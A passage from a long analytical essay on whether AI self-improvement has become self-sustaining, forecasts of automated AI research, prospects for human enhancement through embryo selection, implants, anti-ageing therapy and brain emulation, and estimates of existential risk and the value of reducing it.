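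METR is better known for its "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. It is one of the most common measures of AI progress, but a system that fails half the time is too unreliable for important projects. The measure also gets worse as models improve, because a set of tasks can't measure a model that completes nearly all of them.

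Even a perfect measure of AI's ability wouldn't show whether AI is causing its own improvement, since horizons would also lengthen if companies bought more chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a number for this, similar to the reproduction number epidemiologists use for infections. If it is above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, and the effects compound. Progress can be fast even while the number is below 1, and the number can rise above 1 before anybody notices an acceleration.

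### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough attempt to find out. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in human labour, training computing power or other outside inputs. That happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

return to research × gain in research effort from more capable AI × gain in capability from better software

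They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many different benchmarks on one scale. They use 1 for the return to research, as above, and 6.5 for the gain in capability from better software, an estimate based on how scores have risen with computing power. The remaining number therefore has to be at least 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

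The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, while 15% a point would have produced a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, so they conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

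This conclusion is less certain than it sounds. One estimate they list has AI software improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples each year, the return to research is then about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, already below the 9%. But a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over 16 points would be only 2% to 4% a point. Either change affects the conclusion more than the difference between 9% and 15% does.

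The futurist Ramez Naam is more pessimistic about the loop, calculating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation gives a shortfall of less than twofold with Anthropic's fourfold estimate, but about 3.5- to 7-fold with the figures from METR's survey, which is much closer to Naam's range. Better measurements of how much AI helps researchers could therefore remove much of the disagreement.

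Two METR researchers who co-wrote the paper say in a METR (2026) note that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration, and that they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, which the paper gives as a reason to expect stronger feedback in future. An average over the past two years may therefore understate how much the next point on the index would raise research productivity.

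Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. AI improves most easily at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, and making AI software more efficient is partly such a task. Cunningham and colleagues think systems could improve quickly at these tasks while advancing slowly in messier work that matters more to the economy. Politics could also interfere. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, which would count as a small defeater in Chalmers's sense.

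GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published two weeks after the economists' paper, expresses more alarm. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They point out that only thousands of people work on frontier AI, and that companies can run many copies of an AI system in parallel. Fully automating AI research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, who would help build still better AI systems. The authors think preliminary evidence suggests that this could overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks.

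Hinton and his co-authors acknowledge that limited hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). The two papers are therefore compatible. The economists estimate that the loop probably isn't self-sustaining now, and Hinton and his co-authors argue that governments should prepare in case it becomes so. Several of these co-authors work for companies that would gain if people believed their products were powerful, though they signed in a personal capacity and want those companies strictly supervised.

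### Forecasts for people aged 20, 40 and 70

Forecasts differ partly because people are forecasting different events. In *AI Researchers' Views*, sceptics and believers disagreed even about how capable a system must be to improve itself without help. An AI that can do AI research might still be a poor doctor, and an AI that is better than every expert might take years to change how most people live.

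| Who | Event | Date or odds | Ages by then of people now 20, 40 and 70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mowshowitz | AI that fully automates AI research | somewhat under 50% in 2027 | 21, 41, 71 |
| Clark | AI that could build its own successor with no human involved | at least 60% by the end of 2028 | 22, 42, 72 |
| Experts and superforecasters, in Cunningham and colleagues | threefold acceleration in "effective compute" | 20% and 8% by 2029 | 23, 43, 73 |
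| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | by 2030 | 24, 44, 74 |
| AI researchers, in Future of Life Institute | technological progress becoming over ten times faster in less than five years | 53% of them gave it at least a 50% chance | no date |

Mowshowitz gives his odds in *Quickly, There's No Time*, where he disagrees with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that apparently puts the chance at 50% or more. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. Clark (2026) makes his forecast in *Automating AI Research* and calls his view "reluctant".

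Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the software. In August 2025, the experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of forecasting) thought a threefold acceleration was plausible but unlikely. They didn't have the evidence from 2026. Their forecast is still the most sceptical in the table, because they gave low odds to something much smaller than a singularity.

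The 53% figure in the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* comes from a still older survey of AI researchers, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023. The figure concerns what would happen if AI took over most research and development. A respondent could think an explosion likely in that case but not expect AI to take over that work until 2100.

The most recent forecasts have also changed a lot in a short time. Early in 2026 Patel would have said that superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. By November he thought AI as good as the best human researchers could be a couple of months away. He may be right to have changed his mind, but a forecast that changes by years in a few months could easily change again. In September, 정 reported in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (2026) that Hinton and his co-authors thought that within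 two years AI could largely automate research projects that take people months. That is a weaker milestone than Patel's, and many of the people best placed to judge don't forecast anything beyond it.

A break could also come without a sudden explosion. The blogger Noah Smith, introducing Naam's essay, says he is agnostic about whether an explosion will happen, but expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" either way. Naam expects AI to progress incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology.

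If everyone lived to 84, the pre-singularity generation would be the people who had already turned 42 when the break came.

Someone who is 70 now passed that age in 1998, so she belongs to the last generation whatever happens. The forecasts affect only whether she lives to see the break. She would be 74 at Patel's date, but she would die in 2040, seven years before the median date in Roodman's model of economic growth.

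If Clark's system arrives at the end of 2028 and changes the world at once, someone who is 40 now will be 42, almost exactly halfway through their life. If the change takes another six years, as in Davidson and colleagues' simulation, they will be 48, with most of their life behind them and perhaps two decades of work still planned.

Someone who is 20 now will live most of her life before the singularity only if it comes after 2048. On Patel's forecast, she would be 24 when it happens and would live another 60 years. On Roodman's, she would be 41, almost exactly halfway through her life. If the short forecasts are right, the last generation to live mostly before the singularity is already middle-aged.

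Longer lives would change this count. If the break came in 2030, a person now 40 would have to reach 89 to have lived most of his life after it, and a person now 70 would have to reach 149.

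## Could people now alive be the last humans without enhancement?

Several well-known writers have made similar claims, though few of them mean exactly this generation. The historian Yuval Noah Harari began a talk at the World Economic Forum in January 2018 by saying "We are probably one of the last generations of homo sapiens", according to TechTalks' *AI, big data and the future of humanity* (2018). He thought people would learn to engineer bodies, brains and minds, and that the results would differ from us more than we differ from Neanderthals. In another talk, transcribed by The Singju Post, he guessed that humans like us would disappear "in a century or two at most". At thirty years to a generation, that leaves room for three to six more generations after ours. The physicist Marcelo Gleiser (2018), in *Biometric Data and the Rise of Digital Dictatorship*, called Harari's view of the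 future very gloomy but possible.

The Australian writer Damien Broderick titled his 1999 book *The Last Mortal Generation*, meaning the last people who would have to die of old age. Shostak expects genetic engineers eventually to produce children who differ from us as much as dogs differ from grey wolves. He thinks AI will matter even more, because it would replace our descendants instead of improving them. He asks readers who doubt that this will happen by 2100 whether they also doubt it will happen in the next thousand years. Many would probably accept the longer timescale, but it spans more than thirty generations.

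The AI executives who declared a singularity in 2026 were mostly talking about machines, not human bodies. Four technologies might still end the era of unaugmented humans.

### Choosing and editing embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and implant one of the embryos. Clinics already test embryos for serious inherited diseases. Selecting for intelligence is harder because thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on it. Geneticists add up the estimated effects of the variants each embryo carries, and the parents pick the embryo with the highest score. In 2013 Bostrom and his colleague Carl Shulman calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos would raise a child's IQ by about 11.5 points, according to Max (*How Humans Are Shaping Our Own Evolution*, 2017).

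The 11.5-point gain assumes that embryos from the same parents differ with a standard deviation of about 7.5 points and that the score ranks them perfectly. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 times 7.5 is about 11.5. Real scores rank embryos imperfectly, and one that captured a tenth of the variation between them would give a gain of only about 3.6 points. American companies now sell scores of this kind, which offer customers a modest shift in the odds.

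Even the full 11.5 points would move an average child only to about the 78th percentile, which is well within the normal human range. Nobody would have altered the child's genome.

Repeated selection could produce larger gains. Shulman told Max that after ten generations a descendant might gain as much as 115 points, though he called the assumptions extremely optimistic. Ten human generations would take 250 to 350 years. Laboratories might shorten each round to six months by turning embryonic stem cells into eggs and sperm, in which case ten rounds would take five years, but no child has yet been born this way.

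Editing could add variants that neither parent has. The tool CRISPR replaces one section of DNA with another, and if scientists use it on an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, the child's descendants can inherit the change. In 2002 Stock thought such changes might be a decade or two away, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. Up to 1% of people already carry a natural mutation that makes HIV infection nearly impossible, so even a perfect result would have given the twins a trait that some ordinary humans have.

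In the best-known gene-editing success of 2025, doctors in Philadelphia designed a treatment to correct a single faulty gene in the liver cells of an infant known as KJ. This was a medical treatment, not an enhancement, and changes to liver cells don't pass to children.

That is still far from enhancement. The physicist Stephen Hsu, whom Max cites, estimated in 2014 that roughly 10,000 variants influence intelligence, so editing fifty of them would change only 0.5 percent. Scientific American's *The Future of Man* adds that most genes do more than one job, so a change that helps with one thing may do harm elsewhere. AI might speed up the search for useful variants, but it would still take about twenty years to find out whether an edited embryo becomes a healthy, cleverer adult.

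### Implants that read the brain

A brain-computer interface records the activity of neurons and turns it into commands for a device. On 25 November 2026 Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, announced that the US Food and Drug Administration would allow its first "pivotal" trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a product. It will test whether people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, can operate digital devices by thought (Engadget, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's work so far, and the implant remains experimental (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

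Neuralink's implant sits in the skull, and a surgical robot inserts its flexible electrodes into the brain. When a paralysed person tries to move a hand, the relevant neurons still fire, and software translates the signal into cursor movement. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, which collects the company's own results, reports that several participants have reached 8 to 10 bits of information a second, the average range for an able-bodied person using a mouse. One exceeded that range in his first week. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining the movement of ten fingers, each standing for a letter.

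For someone who can't move, this is an enormous gain. A healthy person would be having brain surgery in exchange for a mouse.

An implant that enhanced healthy people would have to work much better than their hands, and probably send useful information into the brain as well as out of it. It would also have to be very safe. In January 2026, when it had 21 participants, Neuralink said it had recorded no serious adverse effects from the device. With so few people, that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of serious adverse effects as high as 13%. A patient with no other way to communicate might accept that risk, but few healthy people would.

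Numbers matter too. If the count of implanted people doubled every year from 30, it would take 28 years to reach 8 billion.

Neil Harbisson, an artist born unable to see colour, has arguably gone beyond the normal human range already, with simpler equipment. An antenna fixed to his skull converts colours into vibrations he can hear. Max describes him detecting infrared and ultraviolet light, which other people can't perceive. Like the doped cyclists, he is an exception in a population that hasn't changed.

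### Slowing or reversing ageing

Adult death rates double about every eight years of age, so a 58-year-old is twice as likely to die in the next year as a 50-year-old. If medicine halved the death rate at every age, a 58-year-old would face the risk a 50-year-old faces now, and people would live about eight years longer on average. That is a modest gain, given that halving death rates at every age would do far more than a complete cure for cancer.

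Larger gains require halving death rates repeatedly. Raising life expectancy from 84 to 110 would take three and a quarter halvings, a cut of about 90%.

Some people hope medicine will improve fast enough to stay ahead of ageing. The necessary pace, called "longevity escape velocity", is reached when remaining life expectancy at each age rises by at least a year each year. Someone who is 60 and can expect another 25 years would still have 25 years ahead of her at 61. The idea comes from the biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey. His *Escape Velocity* (2004) puts the rise in death rates at about 10% per year of age, which doubles them in roughly seven years. If they double every eight years instead, each birthday raises a person's risk by 9%. Death rates at every age would have to fall by about 8% a year to cancel this out, so medicine would have to halve them every eight years, indefinitely. A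 fall of 2% a year would add just under three months of life expectancy annually.

De Grey proposes repairing the damage that ageing causes, not just slowing it, and sorts that damage into seven categories. If the first therapies extended healthy life by 30%, he argues, recipients would gain about 20 years, during which researchers could develop better therapies. He therefore claims that the first person to live to 1,000 is probably only 5 to 10 years younger than the first to reach 150. In 2004 he thought effective human therapies were at least 25 years away and could take 100. That would mean they arrive between 2029 and 2104, when a person now 20 would be 98.

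Demographic data suggest otherwise. The longevity researcher Jay Olshansky and his colleagues argued in 2024 that radical life extension is implausible in this century. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article from the advocacy site Lifespan.io, reports that they define "radical" as a gain of about 0.3 years of life expectancy per calendar year. Escape velocity would require gains more than three times as fast.

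A study of Hong Kong, the United States and eight countries with very high life expectancy found that gains in life expectancy had slowed markedly since 1990. On average, 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born recently in these places can expect to reach 100. Raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would require death rates to fall by 20.3%, while raising men's from 82 to 83 would require a 9.5% fall. The eight-year rule predicts a drop of about 8% for both, so it fits the men's figure much better and may overstate how much medicine can extend life once most people already die very old.

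William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing, notes that average life expectancy rose between 1990 and 2019 in the countries studied, while maximum lifespan stayed the same (*Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits*, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024).

De Grey replied that the data show only that large gains need fundamental breakthroughs against ageing, and that the paper's title calls such breakthroughs implausible without giving a reason. Mark Hamalainen, of the Longevity Biotech Fellowship, said the paper assesses the present research system correctly but leaves out the possibility of changing it. The biologist Steven Austad, who bet Olshansky in 2000 that the first person to reach 150 had already been born, said the paper changed nothing about their bet.

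De Grey's logic is sound, since death rates under existing medicine can't rule out a new kind of medicine. Olshansky and his colleagues concede this, writing that the limits are "not brick walls for longevity". But the possibility of a breakthrough isn't evidence that one is coming. According to TIME, Olshansky thinks that further large gains would require treatments that target ageing directly, and that we don't have them yet.

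Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, followed people by year of birth in 23 rich countries. Between the cohorts of 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the best-performing country rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. Had that continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Six forecasting methods instead give gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, and none of the cohorts up to 2000 reaches an average of 100. In Switzerland, which they examined in detail, over half of the slowdown came from deaths before the age of five, which are now too rare to fall much further. Only 5% came from ages above 60. The slowdown therefore explains why the old trend can't be expected to produce very long lives, but it gives almost no evidence about whether scientists can slow ageing.

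That evidence has to come from biology, and most of it concerns animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025) recounts that silencing one gene nearly doubled a worm's lifespan. It also describes two other approaches: clearing out cells that have stopped working and secrete inflammatory signals, and reprogramming old cells to a younger state.

*World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reports that cell reprogramming was first used in a human patient in 2026. The method grew out of Shinya Yamanaka's discovery that four genes can return adult cells to an embryo-like state, for which he shared a Nobel Prize (Park, 2026, *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*). A cell that went all the way back would stop doing its job, so the company Life Biosciences (2026) uses only three of the genes, for a limited time. Doctors inject a virus carrying the genes into the eye, and the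 patient takes a daily antibiotic for eight weeks to keep the genes switched on.

In October the company reported on the first three participants, all with glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. None had a serious adverse event in 56 days. In two, at least 28% of the points in a standard visual-field test improved by more than 4 decibels. The trial had no comparison group, so chance or practice at the test could explain some of the gain.

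Even a complete success would restore one kind of cell in one organ. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025) doubts that reprogramming or any other prominent proposal will let people live as long as they like, because the body's systems depend on each other and changing them all without serious side effects is extremely hard. The longevity physician David Barzilai (2026), in *Healthy life extension*, supports the goal but agrees that anyone claiming to modify ageing should show hard outcomes in mammals, not just better biomarkers. In humans that outcome is a longer life, and a trial measuring it in healthy adults could take decades.

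Living longer can also mean more years in poor health. Between 1990 and 2016, American men gained 4.5 years of life expectancy and women gained 2.4, but about a quarter of the men's gain and a third of the women's was years in poor health, according to *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (2026).

A drug that let everyone live to 95 in good health would be a major achievement, but their lifespans would still fall within the existing human range, since the longest verified life is 122 years.

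### Running a brain in software

Brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in enough detail for a computer to reproduce how it works. Researchers would preserve the brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph them, trace every neuron and connection, and simulate the whole network. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and emulation has no human trials like those of Neuralink or Life Biosciences.

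In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, about 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram leaves out much of what an emulation needs, such as how strongly each neuron responds and how its connections change with learning. Faster computers would help run the simulation but wouldn't supply these missing measurements.

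Emulation also fits awkwardly with the idea of a last unenhanced human, because copying a person into a computer doesn't alter the original, who may still be alive and unenhanced if the scan is harmless. But competition from the copies could end the human era. Scientific American quotes a 2004 essay in which Bostrom imagines people uploading themselves and making many copies, until the useful parts of their minds can be separated and recombined. Standardised parts would work together better and earn more, and eventually "there might be no niche for mental architectures of a human kind."

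This worry is coherent, but it resembles the worry about AI more than the hope of enhancement. Shostak treats uploading and replacement by machines as one development. If emulations ever displace ordinary people, the last unenhanced humans will be those they displaced, whether or not anyone chose to enhance them.

### From the first enhanced child to the last unenhanced one

People now alive would be the last unenhanced generation only if nearly everyone born after them were enhanced. That takes much longer than enhancing the first person, so all these technologies could succeed without making this generation the last.

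Suppose about 130 million babies are born every year, as now, and the first truly enhanced child is born in 2035. By 2045, 1% of newborns are enhanced. The share then follows the S-shaped curve common for new technologies, reaching half in 2075 and 99% in 2105.

| Year | Share of births enhanced | Unenhanced babies born that year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2035 | the first child | 130 million |
| 2045 | 1% | 129 million |
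| 2060 | 9% | 118 million |
| 2075 | 50% | 65 million |
| 2090 | 91% | 12 million |
| 2105 | 99% | 1.3 million |
| 2120 | 99.9% | 130,000 |

In this example, unenhanced babies fall to 1% of births 70 years after the first enhanced child is born. About 5.2 billion unenhanced people are born in between. One born in 2105 who lived to 84 would die in 2189, and today's youngest babies would be 79 when that person was born. The last mostly unenhanced generation would be the children and grandchildren of people who are young now.

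The curve probably overestimates how quickly enhancement would spread. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, and Stock wrote 24 years later that IVF accounted for fewer than 1% of births in the United States, one of the richest countries. Embryo enhancement would have to start with IVF or something like it, so it would miss every unplanned pregnancy.

Uptake could also be much faster. If every baby born from 2035 on were enhanced, people now alive and the roughly 1.2 billion children born over the next nine years would be the last humans without enhancement. But that would require parents all over the world to adopt a new treatment before anyone had seen how the first children turned out.

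Stock's best argument for wide uptake is competition. When one cyclist takes a drug that works, others have to take it too or lose, and Stock expects parents to seek an edge for their children in the same way. He also doubts that cost will confine enhancement to the rich. In 1994, when median US income was around $38,000, people with family incomes under $50,000 had two thirds of the country's 400,000 cosmetic operations. Worldwide, though, cost is a bigger obstacle. At $10,000 a child, enhancing every baby would cost $1.3 trillion a year, only about 1% of world output, but many of those babies are born in countries where $10,000 is several years' income.

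A ban could delay the birth of the last unenhanced person even if it failed to prevent the birth of the first enhanced one. Stock thinks bans will fail, because stopping human genetic modification would require blocking molecular biology research that nearly everyone supports. Max found in 2017 that nobody he spoke to expected the international moratorium on heritable changes to last. They may be right that someone will always go ahead, but a country with a tenth of the world's births could keep 13 million babies a year unenhanced by enforcing a ban, even if every other country gave up.

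One of Stock's own predictions suggests that bans, difficulty or lack of demand can hold back a technology for a long time. In 1998 he told the scientist who had cloned Dolly the sheep that human cloning would likely happen within a decade, but there has still been no verified case.

Some parents would refuse even a free and legal treatment, on religious grounds or because they like people as they are. If 5% did so permanently, 6.5 million unenhanced babies would be born every year. Their share of births might also grow. Suppose refusers average three children and everyone else 1.8, and the children make the same choice as their parents. People without enhancement would then make up about 20% of births after three generations and just over half after six.

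Another difficulty, according to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, is that each enhanced cohort will soon be obsolete if genetic enhancement keeps improving. If each year's edits added one more IQ point than the last year's, someone born in 2040 would compete for jobs at 30 with 20-year-olds who were ten points cleverer. She couldn't get the newer edits, because her parents had to choose hers when she was an embryo.

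His argument applies best to advantages that depend on being ahead of others. A woman whose genes protect her from heart disease loses nothing when the next cohort is also protected from cancer. Where the argument does apply, each enhanced cohort would soon fall behind the next, so being among the last unenhanced people is less special than it sounds.

Treatments that work on adults could spread much faster because they needn't wait for new births. If a pill that stopped ageing arrived in 2045, billions of people now alive could take it within a few years and be among the first enhanced humans. The last humans without enhancement would be those who died too soon to get the pill or refused it. Adult treatments therefore create the opposite problem for the claim, since fewer people now alive would remain unenhanced if the treatments came quickly.

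### Old bodies in a new world

One objection is that humans enhanced themselves long ago. Writing extends their memory, phones connect them to almost anyone, and vaccines change how their immune systems respond. The geneticist George Church told Max that most selection today happens in "culture and language, computers and clothing". A useful mutation might take a hundred thousand years to spread through humanity, while a new phone could spread in a week.

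Church has a good point about where human power comes from, but writing and phones are tools outside the body, so they leave people unaugmented in the sense that matters for this claim. Vaccination is a harder case because it makes a lasting change inside the body. But the resistance it gives is usually like that of someone who has recovered from the disease, so it stays within the normal human range.

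The objection does suggest a different future, in which AI changes nearly everything and human bodies stay much as they are. Shulman pointed out to Max that within ten generations computer programs will probably outperform even the most enhanced human at everything. Parents who want a cleverer child to help her career might then see little reason to pay for enhancement. The pressure to compete, which is Stock's main reason to expect wide uptake, would weaken just as the technology became available.

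AI might reduce demand for higher intelligence but not for anti-ageing treatments, because people would still want to be healthy and live longer. It could also speed up research into both kinds of enhancement, but biology would still limit how soon the results reached everyone. Even if an AI designed a perfect embryo edit in 2030, the first child to carry it would not turn 18 until about 2049, and unenhanced people and their machines would have run the world throughout her childhood.

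## Is humanity in unusual danger now, and would the danger end?

Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, which suggests that natural disasters seldom wipe out a species like ours. If they had carried even a 1% risk of extinction each century, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a trillion. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites a tighter estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, based on past natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammals. They put natural extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century.

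So if humanity is in unusual danger now, the danger must come from things people have made. A nuclear war between superpowers first became possible in 1949. Matthew Rendall argues in his 2024 essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* that such a war might kill most people but probably not everyone. If the survivors rebuilt, the war would be the worst event in history but not an existential catastrophe.

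Engineered pathogens could be worse. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, worries that small groups or even individuals will soon be able to design viruses far deadlier than natural ones. He cites Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found in a 2014 book that the main obstacle to bioweapons had been the difficulty of the laboratory work, not access to materials. AI that can teach people to do that work would weaken the obstacle. AI would also be dangerous in itself if people failed to control it, as Bostrom fears.

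No engineered virus or AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on this scale, so nobody can calculate the risk from past cases, and the estimates are mostly judgements.

### Estimates of the risk

The best-known estimate is Toby Ord's considered judgement, in his book *The Precipice* (2020), that there is a one in six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. According to David Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*, Ord puts the risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000 and all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000. Most of the one in six therefore comes from other human activities, and Ord attributes a large part of it to engineered pathogens and AI.

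Thorstad also cites an estimate by the astronomer Martin Rees and a survey of people at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. Rendall discusses a figure from the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, and a criticism of it by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng.

| Who | Event | Estimate | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rees, 2003 | collapse of civilisation by 2100 | 50% | personal judgement |
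| Stern Review, 2007 | extinction | 0.1% a year, or 9.5% a century | assumption used to discount the future |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | extinction by 2100 | 19% | median answer of participants |
| Ord, 2020 | existential catastrophe by 2100 | 17% | personal judgement |
| Ng | extinction | at most 0.01% a year, or 1% a century | view that Stern's figure is at least ten times too high |

Some of this disagreement is only apparent. Rees's 50% is compatible with Ord's 17%, because civilisation could collapse and recover. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are probably more worried about them than most people are.

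But estimates of a single danger can differ much more. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, describes three methods that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used to estimate the expected number of existential biological catastrophes per century. One method gave between 5 and 20 per thousand centuries, and another between 1.6 and 80 per million centuries. The highest of these figures is 12,500 times the lowest.

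Clancy prefers to rely on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which recruited 170 people, half of them superforecasters and half experts on the dangers in question. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then debated them in mixed groups. They could change their answers after each stage, and most spent dozens of hours on the exercise. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They couldn't do that for questions about 2100, so on some questions they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

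The two groups still disagreed at the end. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median expert gave 10.25%. They disagreed far more about extinction. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual risk 140 times higher than the superforecasters' do. He leans towards the superforecasters, who have better records, but those records are on short-term questions and may not show much about their judgement of events in 2100. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity. All the forecasts date from 2022, before most of the progress in AI that now worries people.

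These estimates are too uncertain to show whether the risk this century is nearer 1% or 20%, but they support the claim that the danger is unusual. Even if Ord's total were a hundred times too high, it would still be about 17 times his figure for natural risk.

### Have the perils already begun?

The answer depends on the technology. Nuclear weapons have threatened civilisation since before most people now alive were born. Clancy uses "time of perils" only for biological danger, and mainly considers a future in which the annual risk jumps once new techniques reach people who would misuse them.

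He converted the tournament participants' answers into annual risks to see whether they expected such a jump. The table gives the chance that an engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity.

| Group | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.04% a year | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Experts | 0.18% a year | 0.35% | 0.05% |

The experts' figures look like a time of perils, since the risk nearly doubles after 2030 and then falls to a seventh of its peak. The superforecasters' figures barely change, so on their view the danger may already have begun, or there may be no distinct perilous period. Clancy calls this weak evidence because most of the changes are much smaller than the spread of opinion within each group.

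Whether science should slow down depends partly on when the perils begin. Clancy imagines a parent who could pause science for a year, so that her child would spend one year less in the time of perils. Let d be everyone's extra chance of dying in each perilous year. Without the pause, the child faces that risk for one more year. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2d lifetimes. But the year of science would improve the grandchild's life by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. This benefit equals the expected loss when d is about 0.19%.

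The tournament's forecasts imply that d is only 0.002% to 0.04%, so on these figures she shouldn't pause science. That could change if the technology might end civilisation. If the experts are right and the long-run future is worth more than a hundred years of present welfare, it's better not to speed science up in one version of Clancy's model. But if the perils have already begun, or will begin whatever scientists do, a pause can't delay them and would only lose people a year of medical progress.

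### How permanent danger reduces the value of prevention

Thorstad argues that if the danger to humanity never ends, greater danger does not make reducing it more important, even though it seems obvious that it would.

He starts from a model that Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives that century, so the expected value of the future is

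v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r

At a risk of 20%, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, and leave later risks unchanged. This raises the chance of surviving the century by two percentage points. Survival is worth 5v, for this century plus the four that humanity can then expect, so the gain is 2% of 5v, or 0.1v. If the risk were 0.2% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would add only 0.02 points to the chance of survival, but survival would be worth 500v, so the gain would still be 0.1v. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv, whatever r is, so even removing the risk entirely would be worth only v, the value of one century.

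Pessimism lowers the value of reducing risk even more when people compare equal drops in percentage points. A one-point drop is worth 0.05v if the risk is 20%, but 0.5v if it is 2%.

Assumptions about future danger can make a large difference to practical decisions. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1%. Using their highest estimates of that risk, they calculated that each year of life saved would cost between 12.5 cents and $5. They assumed that nothing else would destroy humanity for a million years. Thorstad added other dangers, for a total risk of 20% a century, and the cost rose to between $50 and $200. He estimates that the best global health programmes save a year of life for about $100.

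Prevention is worth more if later centuries will be better than ours, but neither linear nor quadratic growth in value makes it overwhelmingly important. If the first century is worth v, the second 2v, the third 3v and so on, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v. If value grows with the square of time, the same reduction is worth 4.5v.

A much bigger increase would be enough. Suppose that after ten centuries people have spread among the stars and produce a billion times as much value per century as we do, though the risk stays at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 11 million v. Thorstad doubts that people will expand so rapidly and points out that the expansion would have to start soon. He may be right, but his conclusion depends on later centuries being at most moderately better than ours.

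### What a time of perils changes

Thorstad thinks the most promising way to defend the importance of prevention is to suppose that the danger will end. Let the risk be r for N centuries, then fall permanently to a lower level, r_l. A safe future is worth V_SAFE = v(1−r_l)/r_l, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

fv[1−(1−r)^N] + r(1−r)^(N−1)·f·V_SAFE

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and cannot exceed fv. The second term is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of safety.

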